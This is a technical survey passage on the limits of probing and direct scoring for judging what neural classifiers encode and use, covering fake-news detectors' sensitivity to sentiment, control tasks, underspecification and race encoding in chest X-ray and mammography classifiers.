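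| What the detector does | Positive texts right | Negative texts right | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls negative texts fake and positive ones real | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Calls a text real if it contains a certain word, found in 80% of positive and 40% of negative texts | 800 | 600 | 70 |
| Calls emotional texts fake and neutral ones real | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

The second detector's accuracy would rise clearly, from 50 to 70 per cent, without the detector responding to sentiment at all. It gives the same answer for any two texts that contain the word, however much they differ in sentiment. Other detectors would also score 70 per cent. One might recognise sentiment perfectly in the 40 per cent of texts with the strongest language and guess on the rest. Another might be a head from the geometric model, about 75 degrees from the sentiment direction. These three detectors would behave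 very differently on new texts.

Probes have the same weakness. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that predicts the grammatical category of words from a language model's representations with 85 per cent accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may only be identifying the word and getting the category as a by-product. The paper recommends controlling for correlated features. A simple way to do so in direct scoring is to compare positive and negative texts that are alike in the suspected cue, though somebody has to suspect the cue first. The second detector's advantage would disappear in such a comparison.

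Even a near-perfect score may not single out one direction. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* ran contrast-consistent search repeatedly, each time requiring a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. The geometric model allows this even if only one direction carries the information. Twenty directions can be perpendicular to one another while each has a cosine of 0.22 with the same sentiment direction. Each would score 67 per cent with m = 2 and almost 99 per cent with m = 10. When an encoder separates positive from negative text very well, a head only slightly aligned with sentiment can therefore score highly.

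The third detector relies heavily on emotion, but its score doesn't show this. All 2,000 texts in the test are emotional, so it calls all of them fake and gets half of them right. On a test of emotional against neutral texts, it would score 100 per cent. Some real detectors do treat neutral and emotional texts differently. A flat score is therefore evidence only that a detector doesn't rely on the contrast in the test set. To rule out reliance on emotion, researchers would also have to compare both positive and negative texts with neutral ones.

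Even if a classifier does respond to sentiment, it is not necessarily relying on a shortcut, because an attribute can be related to a label in several ways, some of them dependable.

### Controls that rule out other explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should check methods for explaining neural networks by running the whole analysis on networks that can't contain what the analysis is meant to find. The title refers to a similar experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found "activity" related to the people's emotions because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

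In one of its own examples, the researchers trained probes to classify the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, using every layer of the pretrained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. At every layer, the probes on the pretrained network did much better than guessing. But their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. Random layers preserve information about which words a text contains, and a probe can classify sentiment fairly well from the words alone.

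For direct scoring on a frozen encoder, the simplest equivalent is a large set of untrained heads. If B of them go through the same test, the paper's rule for the p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained heads that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random heads, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A low value means that a random head on the same encoder would rarely score as high as the detector. This test is more useful than a calculation based only on the number of test texts, because even in the evenly spread model, scores vary about three times as much with the choice of random head as with the sampling of 2,000 texts.

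Training can change a head's sentiment score whatever the labels are, and a comparison with untrained heads doesn't reveal this. An untrained head may give every text the same answer because of a rogue dimension. Training on almost any labels will move its boundary towards the middle of the texts, and its sentiment score can then move away from 50 in either direction. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the labels, so that "fake" and "real" have no systematic relation to the texts, and train as usual. They need many shuffles, because with 600 training texts the correlation between sentiment and shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so some shuffles will link the two slightly by chance. If the real detector's score stands out from the scores of many detectors trained on shuffled labels, the rise must come from the actual labels and not from training itself.

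Training on the actual labels could still raise the score for reasons other than their link with sentiment. For example, learning to recognise fake news might involve learning about exaggeration, which might also help with film reviews. To rule this out, researchers need to train a detector on attribute-balanced data, in which sentiment has no link to the label. The study by Wan and colleagues lacks this control.

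Scoring the detector on a placebo attribute, such as formality, tests whether the rise is specific to sentiment. If only sentiment was linked to the label in training, the detector's score on formal versus informal text should hardly change. If that score rises as much as the sentiment score, the detector has probably learned something broader, such as a difference between plain and showy writing. Another option is to put the placebo in the training data. Wan and colleagues had already trained detectors on news in which formality was linked to the label, and scoring those detectors on film reviews would have shown how much any stylistic link raises the sentiment score.

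Using several sentiment datasets helps to rule out cues peculiar to one of them. The second invented detector scores 70 per cent where its word is twice as common in positive texts. It would score 50 per cent on a dataset where half of the positive and half of the negative texts contain the word, and 35 per cent on one where 30 per cent of positive and 60 per cent of negative texts contain it. A detector that responds to sentiment should do well on all three. Wan and colleagues used two sources of text, which is better than one, but two collections of reviews could easily share a cue. A mix of tweets, letters and product reviews would be a harder test.

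Finally, researchers can vary how strongly the attribute and the label are linked in training. An extension of the geometric model suggests what to expect. Add a second direction for a text's content, with fake and real texts centred one unit either side of the midpoint, so that content alone would give the right label 84 per cent of the time. The best-fitting linear head (by least squares) then combines content and sentiment according to how well each predicts the label. With m = 2, it scores as follows on texts whose content is unrelated to their sentiment:

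| Fake texts that are negative (%) | Real texts that are negative (%) | Accuracy on sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 56.5 |
| 75 | 25 | 68.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 86.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 96.3 |

If the measured scores rise in this way, explanations that don't involve the link become hard to defend, since under them the score would be the same in every row. In the table, a 60–40 split, which could easily arise by accident in a news collection, adds only 6.5 points, compared with 46 for a perfect link. Some collections have stronger links. In AntiVax, the link among the positive and negative tweets falls between the third and fourth rows, though including the neutral tweets, more than 400 of the 1,000, would weaken it.

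A rise that persists under all these checks is good evidence that the head learned, from the link in the training data, to respond to something that correlates with sentiment in many kinds of text. But no number of controls can show that this is sentiment itself rather than something closely correlated with it.

### Underspecification

The remaining uncertainty is an example of a general problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so incidental choices, such as the random starting weights, determine which one it returns.

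One example is a standard model of an epidemic, with one number for how fast the disease spreads (β) and another for how long people stay infectious (D). Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days both start out growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. Even careful fitting of the early data can't distinguish the two epidemics, although about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first and less than 5 per cent at the peak of the second.

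Language models provide a more direct parallel. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two models gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the sentences share their words will answer that it does. On these pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

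A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups among these models. One group used sentence structure and did relatively well on the harder pairs, while the other treated sentences more or less as unordered collections of words. This division did not show in the ordinary test scores. The paper cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups also occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights.

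The same can happen with detectors that agree on both news and film reviews. Suppose an encoder has one number that tracks emotional words and another that tracks the writer's overall verdict. In most reviews the two agree, so a head that uses the first will give the same answers as a head that uses the second, and get the same sentiment score. The heads would give different answers on a sentence like "a wonderful way to waste two hours". Adding sarcastic reviews to the test would separate these two heads, but other heads would still agree on every text in the enlarged test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this problem, called underspecification, as a fundamental limit on any method that studies only inputs and outputs.

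Training a model repeatedly can at least show how far the data determine what it learns. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where the data don't fully determine this, from cases where a misleading cue is part of the best way to predict the training labels. Identically trained models will differ in the first case, as McCoy and colleagues' did, but should all show the same defect in the second. A perfect link between sentiment and label should therefore raise the sentiment score in nearly every run. With the weaker links in ordinary news, some runs may pick up sentiment and others may not, even if all of them detect fake news equally well. Testing a single detector, or only the best of five, can't reveal this variation, so researchers should report the sentiment score of every run.

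## New output layers on frozen disease classifiers

Direct scoring suits a detector whose two outputs can be read as positive and negative text. It is harder to apply to a disease classifier, because an output such as "pneumonia" doesn't obviously correspond to a patient's race. Researchers in medical imaging have therefore mostly used probing, in which they train a new output layer on the frozen network. The method became contentious when researchers used it as evidence that disease classifiers rely on race.

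### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC (area under the curve). For Black patients, this is the share of pairs of one Black and one other patient in which the network gives the Black patient the higher score for "Black". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the geometric model of the previous section, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to about 71 per cent accuracy on two groups of equal size, and 0.98 to about 93 per cent.

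The AUCs for predicting race ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection used in training, and from 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other collections. Chest CT scans gave 0.87 to 0.96 and mammograms 0.81. The researchers looked for a simple cue that would explain these results but found none. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

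These networks were trained on race labels, so the results are about the images, not about disease classifiers. But disease classifiers receive the same images and could learn to use race as a shortcut if it helps predict the disease labels in a hospital's records.

### Recovering race from a disease classifier

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in *Reading Race*, an earlier preprint of the same study. They trained one network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and another to re-identify individual patients. They then froze both networks and gave each a new output layer trained on race labels. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86 with the disease network and 0.83 with the re-identification network. Networks trained on race from the start scored 0.95 to 0.97.

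The researchers had reasoned in advance that a good score would suggest the networks had implicitly learned to recognise race. In the preprint, they also concluded that such networks probably "incorporate these cues in their decision making". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) quote and dispute this passage in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*.

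Neither conclusion follows from the scores, because the researchers had no "before" score and had removed the output layer that makes the disease network's decisions. The main text of the 2022 version omits this experiment. It still says that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but bases this on racial disparities reported in other studies.

### Similar scores from four different networks

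Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) call this form of probing the "supervised prediction layer information test", or SPLIT, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the published version of the reply. The new layer replaces the original output layer and takes the same input, the values from the last layer before the output.

The researchers ran this test on CheXpert, using 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients. They compared four networks of the same design, each with a representation of 1,024 numbers. Two were disease classifiers, one trained on all patients and the other only on White patients. The third was trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth had random weights. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

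| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The White-only classifier could not have learned a link between race and disease, because race did not vary in its training data, and the ImageNet network was trained on no X-rays. Yet race was about as easy to recover from these two networks as from the classifier trained on all patients. Results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet network and for disease classifiers trained on all patients or only on men.

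A network for classifying photographs is so useful for predicting race from X-rays because it computes many general features of an image, such as edges and textures. The new layer only has to find a weighted sum of these features that tends to differ between groups, and 76,205 training X-rays are enough to estimate the weights well. A network with random weights also preserves some information about its input, as it did with the film reviews.

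The ImageNet scores are also close to being scores from before disease training. In a later paper, the same group notes that its CheXpert classifier was pretrained on natural images and then fine-tuned to detect disease. If the ImageNet network was the starting point, disease training raised the AUC for race by at most 0.01. This removes the main reason for thinking that the classifier had learned to recognise race, although training could still have changed how the network encodes race by removing some racial cues and adding others.

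### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

Glocker and colleagues explain the problem with an example in which objects differ in colour (blue or orange) and shape (cross or circle). A network learns to classify colour, and researchers want to know whether it relies on shape. The example is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The two tasks can then be related in three ways:

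- **Separate features.** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs to keep only x₁, and a new layer cannot recover shape from that.
- **Shared features with different weights.** An object is blue if x₁ + x₂ is above zero and a cross if x₁ − x₂ is above zero. Both tasks need both numbers, but if all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, knowing an object's colour gives no information about its shape.
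- **Correlated outputs.** Nearly all blue objects are crosses and nearly all orange ones are circles, so x₁ + x₂ predicts both colour and shape.

Reliance on shape is a concern only when the outputs are correlated. But a new layer trained on shape does well whenever the representation contains the necessary numbers, so it scores close to 100 per cent both with correlated outputs, where it can learn the weights 1 and 1, and with shared features, where it learns 1 and −1. The original colour layer has the weights 1 and 1 in both cases, and the test discards it before measuring anything. Even a very high score therefore doesn't show whether a classifier's output is tied to the attribute or the classifier merely shares features with it.

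A score at chance is more informative than one above chance. If a disease classifier's output tended to be higher for one racial group, the new layer could copy the original weights and score above chance. Glocker and colleagues therefore compare the test to a medical test with 100 per cent sensitivity and unknown specificity, meaning that it flags every classifier that uses race and an unknown number that don't. This slightly overstates the test's sensitivity, because an output could be more extreme in both directions for one group without being higher on average, and a simple new layer might miss that.

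Direct scoring can separate these two cases because it keeps the original output layer. When the colour output is used to predict shape, it is right half the time if the classifier has only shared features, and nearly always if its outputs are correlated. But if colour and shape are correlated in the test data, a perfect colour classifier will also appear to predict shape, even if it doesn't rely on shape. The film reviews in the fake-news experiment avoid this problem because they have no true or fake label. To avoid it with a disease classifier, researchers would need to compare racial groups with similar rates of disease.

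### Examining errors, features and outputs

Glocker and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared the disease classifiers' errors across groups. They set each classifier's threshold so that it answered "no finding" for 20 per cent of the patients for whom that label was wrong. Such an error can leave a sick patient untreated. On CheXpert, the error rate was 23 per cent for Black patients and 20 per cent for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 25 and 19 per cent, respectively.

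These gaps could come from the classifier or from differences between the groups in age and disease rates. Black patients in CheXpert, for example, were on average five to eight years younger than the others. The researchers drew new test sets from the existing ones, balancing race, age and disease rates. The error rate for "no finding" was then 20 per cent in all three racial groups on CheXpert and between 19 and 21 per cent on MIMIC-CXR, so differences between the patients seem to explain most of the original gaps.

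Balancing the test set did not remove the difference between Black and White patients for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. On CheXpert, the classifier still found 72 per cent of cases in Black patients and 78 per cent in White patients. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms for Black patients, but not enough to make up for the missed cases.

To find out whether race was behind this, the researchers trained a network with one encoder and three output layers to predict disease, race and sex together. If knowing a patient's race helped to detect disease, the extra labels might have improved disease detection, but the AUC for disease hardly changed. That could also be because the original classifier already recognised race well enough to exploit it. The researchers reply that race should then have been about as easy to recover from the original classifier as from the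 combined network, but the combined network's AUC for race was about 0.17 higher. This is a reasonable argument against a strong encoding of race in the original classifier, but a classifier can also use a weak one.

They also examined the representations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the disease classifier, the first direction separated patients by disease, with no visible separation by race or sex. Younger patients did cluster near "no finding", as expected, because age is strongly related to disease. In the combined network, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. These directions are always perpendicular, but disease and race could have fallen on the same one. That they didn't suggests that the network uses shared features for both but weights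 them differently. This evidence is indirect, because an output layer can rely on directions with little variation, which such plots don't show.

Statistical tests on the classifier's outputs, however, found that scores for pleural effusion had a different distribution in Black patients than in White or Asian patients, and that scores for "no finding" differed between Asian patients and the other two groups. These tests used the balanced test set and the original output layer, so they are more direct evidence about the classifier's decisions than the results from the new layers. But they don't show why the scores differ. The classifier might respond to race, or the groups might differ in how severe their disease is or how accurately doctors had diagnosed it. The researchers conclude that they found no strong evidence that the classifiers use race, but that they may have missed weak links.

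### Breast-density classifiers trained on one racial group

A study of mammograms also included a comparison with a White-only classifier. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, trained networks to sort mammograms into four levels of breast density, which matters because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours. Their collection covered 23,057 women. A density classifier could use race as a shortcut, since dense breasts (the top two levels) appeared in 41 per cent of test examinations for Black women, 52 per cent for White women and 73 per cent for Asian women.

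The researchers trained one network on Black women, one on White women and one on both groups. They then froze each network and trained a new layer to tell Black from White women.

| Network | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Density, Black women only | 0.808 |
| Density, White women only | 0.828 |
| Density, both groups | 0.792 |
| Trained directly on race | 0.951 |

Only the network trained on both groups could have learned a link between race and density, but it had the lowest score of the three, so exposure to racial variation did not make race easier to recover. The single-race networks are a much better baseline for the 0.792 than chance, because race information that also appears in them can't have come from a racial shortcut. The comparison did not include an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of the score came from density training of any kind.

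Khara and colleagues say that their findings give confidence that the density classifier doesn't use race. The new layers alone can't support that, because all three networks might encode the same racial differences while only the mixed network's original output layer uses them to predict density. Stronger evidence is that the mixed network was similarly accurate for Black, White and Asian women, at 81.9, 83.0 and 82.2 per cent, although its training data included no Asian women. But a classifier could be equally accurate for two groups while overestimating density in one and underestimating it in the other.

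### Encoding and unequal error rates

Comparing many classifiers also gives probing scores a reference point. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and its settings, and trained others on skin and eye images. For all three image types, new output layers on frozen disease classifiers predicted patients' attributes well above chance.

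The researchers also measured each network's fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30 percentage points. They then examined whether the networks from which an attribute was easiest to recover also had the largest gaps:

| Task and attribute | Correlation (R) |
|---|---|
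| "No finding", age | 0.82 |
| "No finding", sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart, age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion, race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung, sex | 0.59 |

Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in fairness gaps that goes along with variation in encoding, between 35 and 67 per cent. This is far more informative than a single AUC, and it makes encoding hard to dismiss as irrelevant. But the researchers conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, which a correlation alone can't show. They acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Some training settings might cause a network both to retain more detail about patients and to spread its errors less evenly across groups, without one causing the other.

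At new hospitals, their networks with the smallest fairness gaps on the original data were often not the fairest. Across 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute, choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to recover led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one that had been fairest on the original data. This suggests that a probing score can help to rank similar classifiers even if its absolute value is hard to interpret.

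### Foundation models

Research has since shifted towards foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Developers now commonly build a disease classifier by training a new output layer on a frozen network. This makes the test more important, because a new output layer may use information that the previous one did not.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined one such model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. The model's developers had pretrained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and gave users access only to its representations. The researchers compared sexes and racial groups along the three main directions of variation in these representations. They found significant differences in 10 of the 12 comparisons, compared with 4 of 12 for their earlier CheXpert classifier. Disease classifiers built on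 the model also performed less evenly across patient groups. For Black patients, performance on pleural effusion was about 11 per cent below the classifiers' own average. The same method had revealed little sign of racial bias in one network but revealed differences in another, although this doesn't show that the encoded differences caused the uneven performance.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also compared a model with people in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model, CheXzero, learned from chest X-rays and their radiology reports without any disease labels. They trained new layers on the frozen model to predict the patients' sex, age and race, and asked three experienced radiologists to judge the same attributes from 480 X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black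 patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

The model therefore encodes information that radiologists can't readily see, so a doctor checking its diagnoses might not notice if they depended on race. But the comparison doesn't show that the model learned this information from X-rays. The new layers were trained on labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no practice at the task. CheXzero also started from the weights of CLIP, a general model of images and text, so a comparison with CLIP would have been more relevant. CheXzero's score of 0.78 for Black patients equals the ImageNet network's score on CheXpert, but the two scores come from different patients.

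In a further test, the researchers measured how closely each X-ray's representation matched sentences such as "The patient's race is Black", without adding a new layer. The AUCs were lower than with new layers but still above chance for most groups. This test resembles direct scoring because it uses the model's own prediction method. It shows that demographic information can affect the model's predictions of demographics, but not that it affects its predictions of disease.

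A recent comparison shows how much a general image encoder can reveal. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed three frozen encoders on CheXpert:

| Encoder | Pretraining | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays, starting from DINOv2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

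All three attributes were easier to recover from DINOv2 than from BiomedCLIP, although only BiomedCLIP had biomedical training. RAD-DINO, which was further trained on X-rays, scored only 0.02 higher than DINOv2 for race and 0.05 higher for age. The conclusion from the ImageNet result therefore also holds for newer and stronger encoders.

Some researchers now acknowledge the limits of probing in their own papers. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) recovered patients' sex and age from several models but noted that this was not enough to conclude that the models use these attributes as shortcuts.

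### Interpreting a single probing score

Suppose a new layer on a hospital's frozen disease classifier predicts race with an AUC of 0.78. This score shows that the X-rays contain information about race and that some of it reaches the last layer in a form that a weighted sum can read. It therefore refutes any claim that the representation is free of racial information. The hospital also has reason to be cautious about training more output layers, particularly on records in which race and diagnosis are linked.

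The score doesn't show where the information came from. For Black patients in the CheXpert experiment, the network with random weights scored 0.67, the ImageNet network 0.78 and the White-only classifier 0.79, so a score of 0.78 from a disease classifier would be unremarkable. Comparing the disease classifier with a network trained directly on race would also show how much of the information about race in the images the disease classifier did not retain.

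Even with all these comparisons, the hospital would not know whether the classifier's diagnoses depend on race. To test for this kind of dependence, researchers change how a classifier encodes an attribute and measure the effect on its predictions. Brown and colleagues vary the strength of the encoding, while Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erases age and sex from the representations of matched patients.

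## Comparing what a network encodes before and after training

Probing a disease classifier once can't show what disease training added to it. Researchers have measured this directly in other networks by training the same kind of probe on a network before and after it learns its target task, or on two networks that differ only in their training data. Training on a label often doesn't make an attribute linked to that label easier to recover.

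### Which features grow and which fade

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used synthetic images so that they could control how each feature related to the label. One dataset showed objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. Another showed large letters made of small copies of a different letter, with the large letter as the "shape" and the small one as the "texture". The researchers trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, from random weights to classify one of the features. They then trained linear probes to predict each feature from the frozen layers of both these networks and untrained ones.

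Even the untrained networks preserved a lot of information. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a probe recovered colour perfectly, and it identified the large and small letters more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to recover, unless the score was already at its maximum. Training also made features unrelated to the label harder to recover, though the probes still did better than guessing.

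Sentiment in fake news is an intermediate case because it correlates with the label but isn't the label. To study such cases, the researchers matched each shape with a colour, for example, and varied how often the two appeared together, from 10 per cent of images (chance level with ten colours) to 90 per cent. Training generally left the correlated feature as easy to recover as it was in the untrained network or made it harder to recover, by about the same amount at most correlation strengths. The feature became slightly easier to recover only at 90 per cent. The researchers had expected it to become easier to recover as the correlation grew stronger.

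When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly encoded one of them: colour rather than shape, and shape rather than texture. The other feature sometimes became harder to recover than it was from an untrained network. The feature they mainly encoded was always the one that had been easier to recover before training, so scoring features before training can help predict which one a network will encode.

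Another experiment used strings of ones and zeros as inputs. Each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can compute, and a hard one, which requires several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, but they could recover the easy feature even when it did not help predict the label. Sentiment is an easy feature for a pretrained text encoder, so a high probe score for sentiment is weak evidence that a detector uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a later study with similar images, showed that the order in which a network learns features also affects how it represents them.

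### Attributes that are encoded but useless

Text networks also encode attributes that were no help in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense doesn't vary in this set, so it can't help to predict the label. For comparison, they trained matching networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated this for grammatical number, using pairs in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

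Probes then predicted the same properties from new sentences. The table shows their accuracy (%) for a network that averages its representations of the words in a sentence. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Property | Twin trained on mixed data | Twin trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

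The twins' scores never differed by more than 2.7 points across four types of network and all three properties. Similarly, race was as easy to recover from disease classifiers trained only on White patients as from the other classifiers.

Much of the information came from pretraining. The networks started with pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full collection but started from random vectors, the score for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still above chance. Twins that started from random vectors again had similar scores, at 63.8 and 63.1 per cent. In a toy task, the researchers had a network judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a "c" well above chance, although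 the letter was irrelevant to the task. A network with random weights might preserve the letter too, so this doesn't show that training taught the network to encode it. Smaller representations did the task equally well but kept less information about the "c".

The twin design would also suit fake-news detectors, provided that training updates the encoder. Suppose a probe recovers sentiment with 80 per cent accuracy from a pretrained encoder, 86 per cent from a detector fine-tuned on news with no link between sentiment and label, and 90 per cent from one fine-tuned on news with such a link. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute all ten points of the gain to the link, but fine-tuning on news without the link already produces six of them.

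### Whether the probe or the network does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the check with randomised labels, which shows how much of a score is due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early pretrained encoder. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might have tag 7 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The table also gives selectivity, the gap between the part-of-speech and control scores.

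| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on parts of speech but by 21.6 on random tags, so its extra capacity mainly helps it memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, didn't consistently make such probes more selective. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should treat probing as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, because judging by accuracy alone favours probes that learn the task themselves.

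Control tasks can change the outcome of a comparison. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The first layer may score higher only because individual words are easier to identify there. Similarly, if fine-tuning makes individual words harder to identify, a probe's score may fall even though the network encodes the attribute as well as before. Researchers therefore need to run a control task both before and after training.

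*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It gives the pretrained model the probing task as a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the study suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that random tags don't guarantee that the representation lacks the relevant information. A representation that identifies the word already contains most of what the control task requires.

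Control tasks are harder to design for sentiment because whole sentences rarely recur, so a probe that memorises random labels for its training sentences gains nothing on new ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent on a two-way task. Such a result shows that the probe can't score well without real labels, but not whether a probe trained on real labels relies on some other cue that recurs in the test set.

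A more demanding control ties the random labels to the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning would restore the correct answer when copied into another run. Early states restored the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were detecting more than position. With news, researchers could give each publisher a random label. A probe that learns these labels easily can recognise publishers, and might be inferring sentiment from the publisher.

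Researchers can also keep the cue out of the test set. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for how many times a letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so memorising words could not help, and they therefore did not use a control task. They found the letter count in early and middle layers, even though the models' own answers were close to random guessing.

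### What fine-tuning does to a probe's score

Even when the probe isn't the problem, its score can change for several reasons. In the geometric model of direct scoring, a good linear probe scores about Φ(m), where m is the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint, divided by the spread of the clouds. If the distance and the spread are both 1, the probe gets 84 per cent right. If training then halves the spread by removing irrelevant differences between texts, accuracy rises to 98 per cent, although the centres haven't moved.

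Training can also move information into the representation that a probe is trained on. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT and the related encoders RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, including judging whether sentences are grammatical and classifying the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, the collection that Wan and colleagues used. They then trained probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. Some probes were trained on the representation of a marker at the start of the sentence, which the classification head also uses, and others on the average of the representations of all the words. The table shows how accuracy changed in the upper six layers, in percentage points.

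| Encoder | Grammar training, marker | Grammar training, average | Sentiment training, marker | Sentiment training, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
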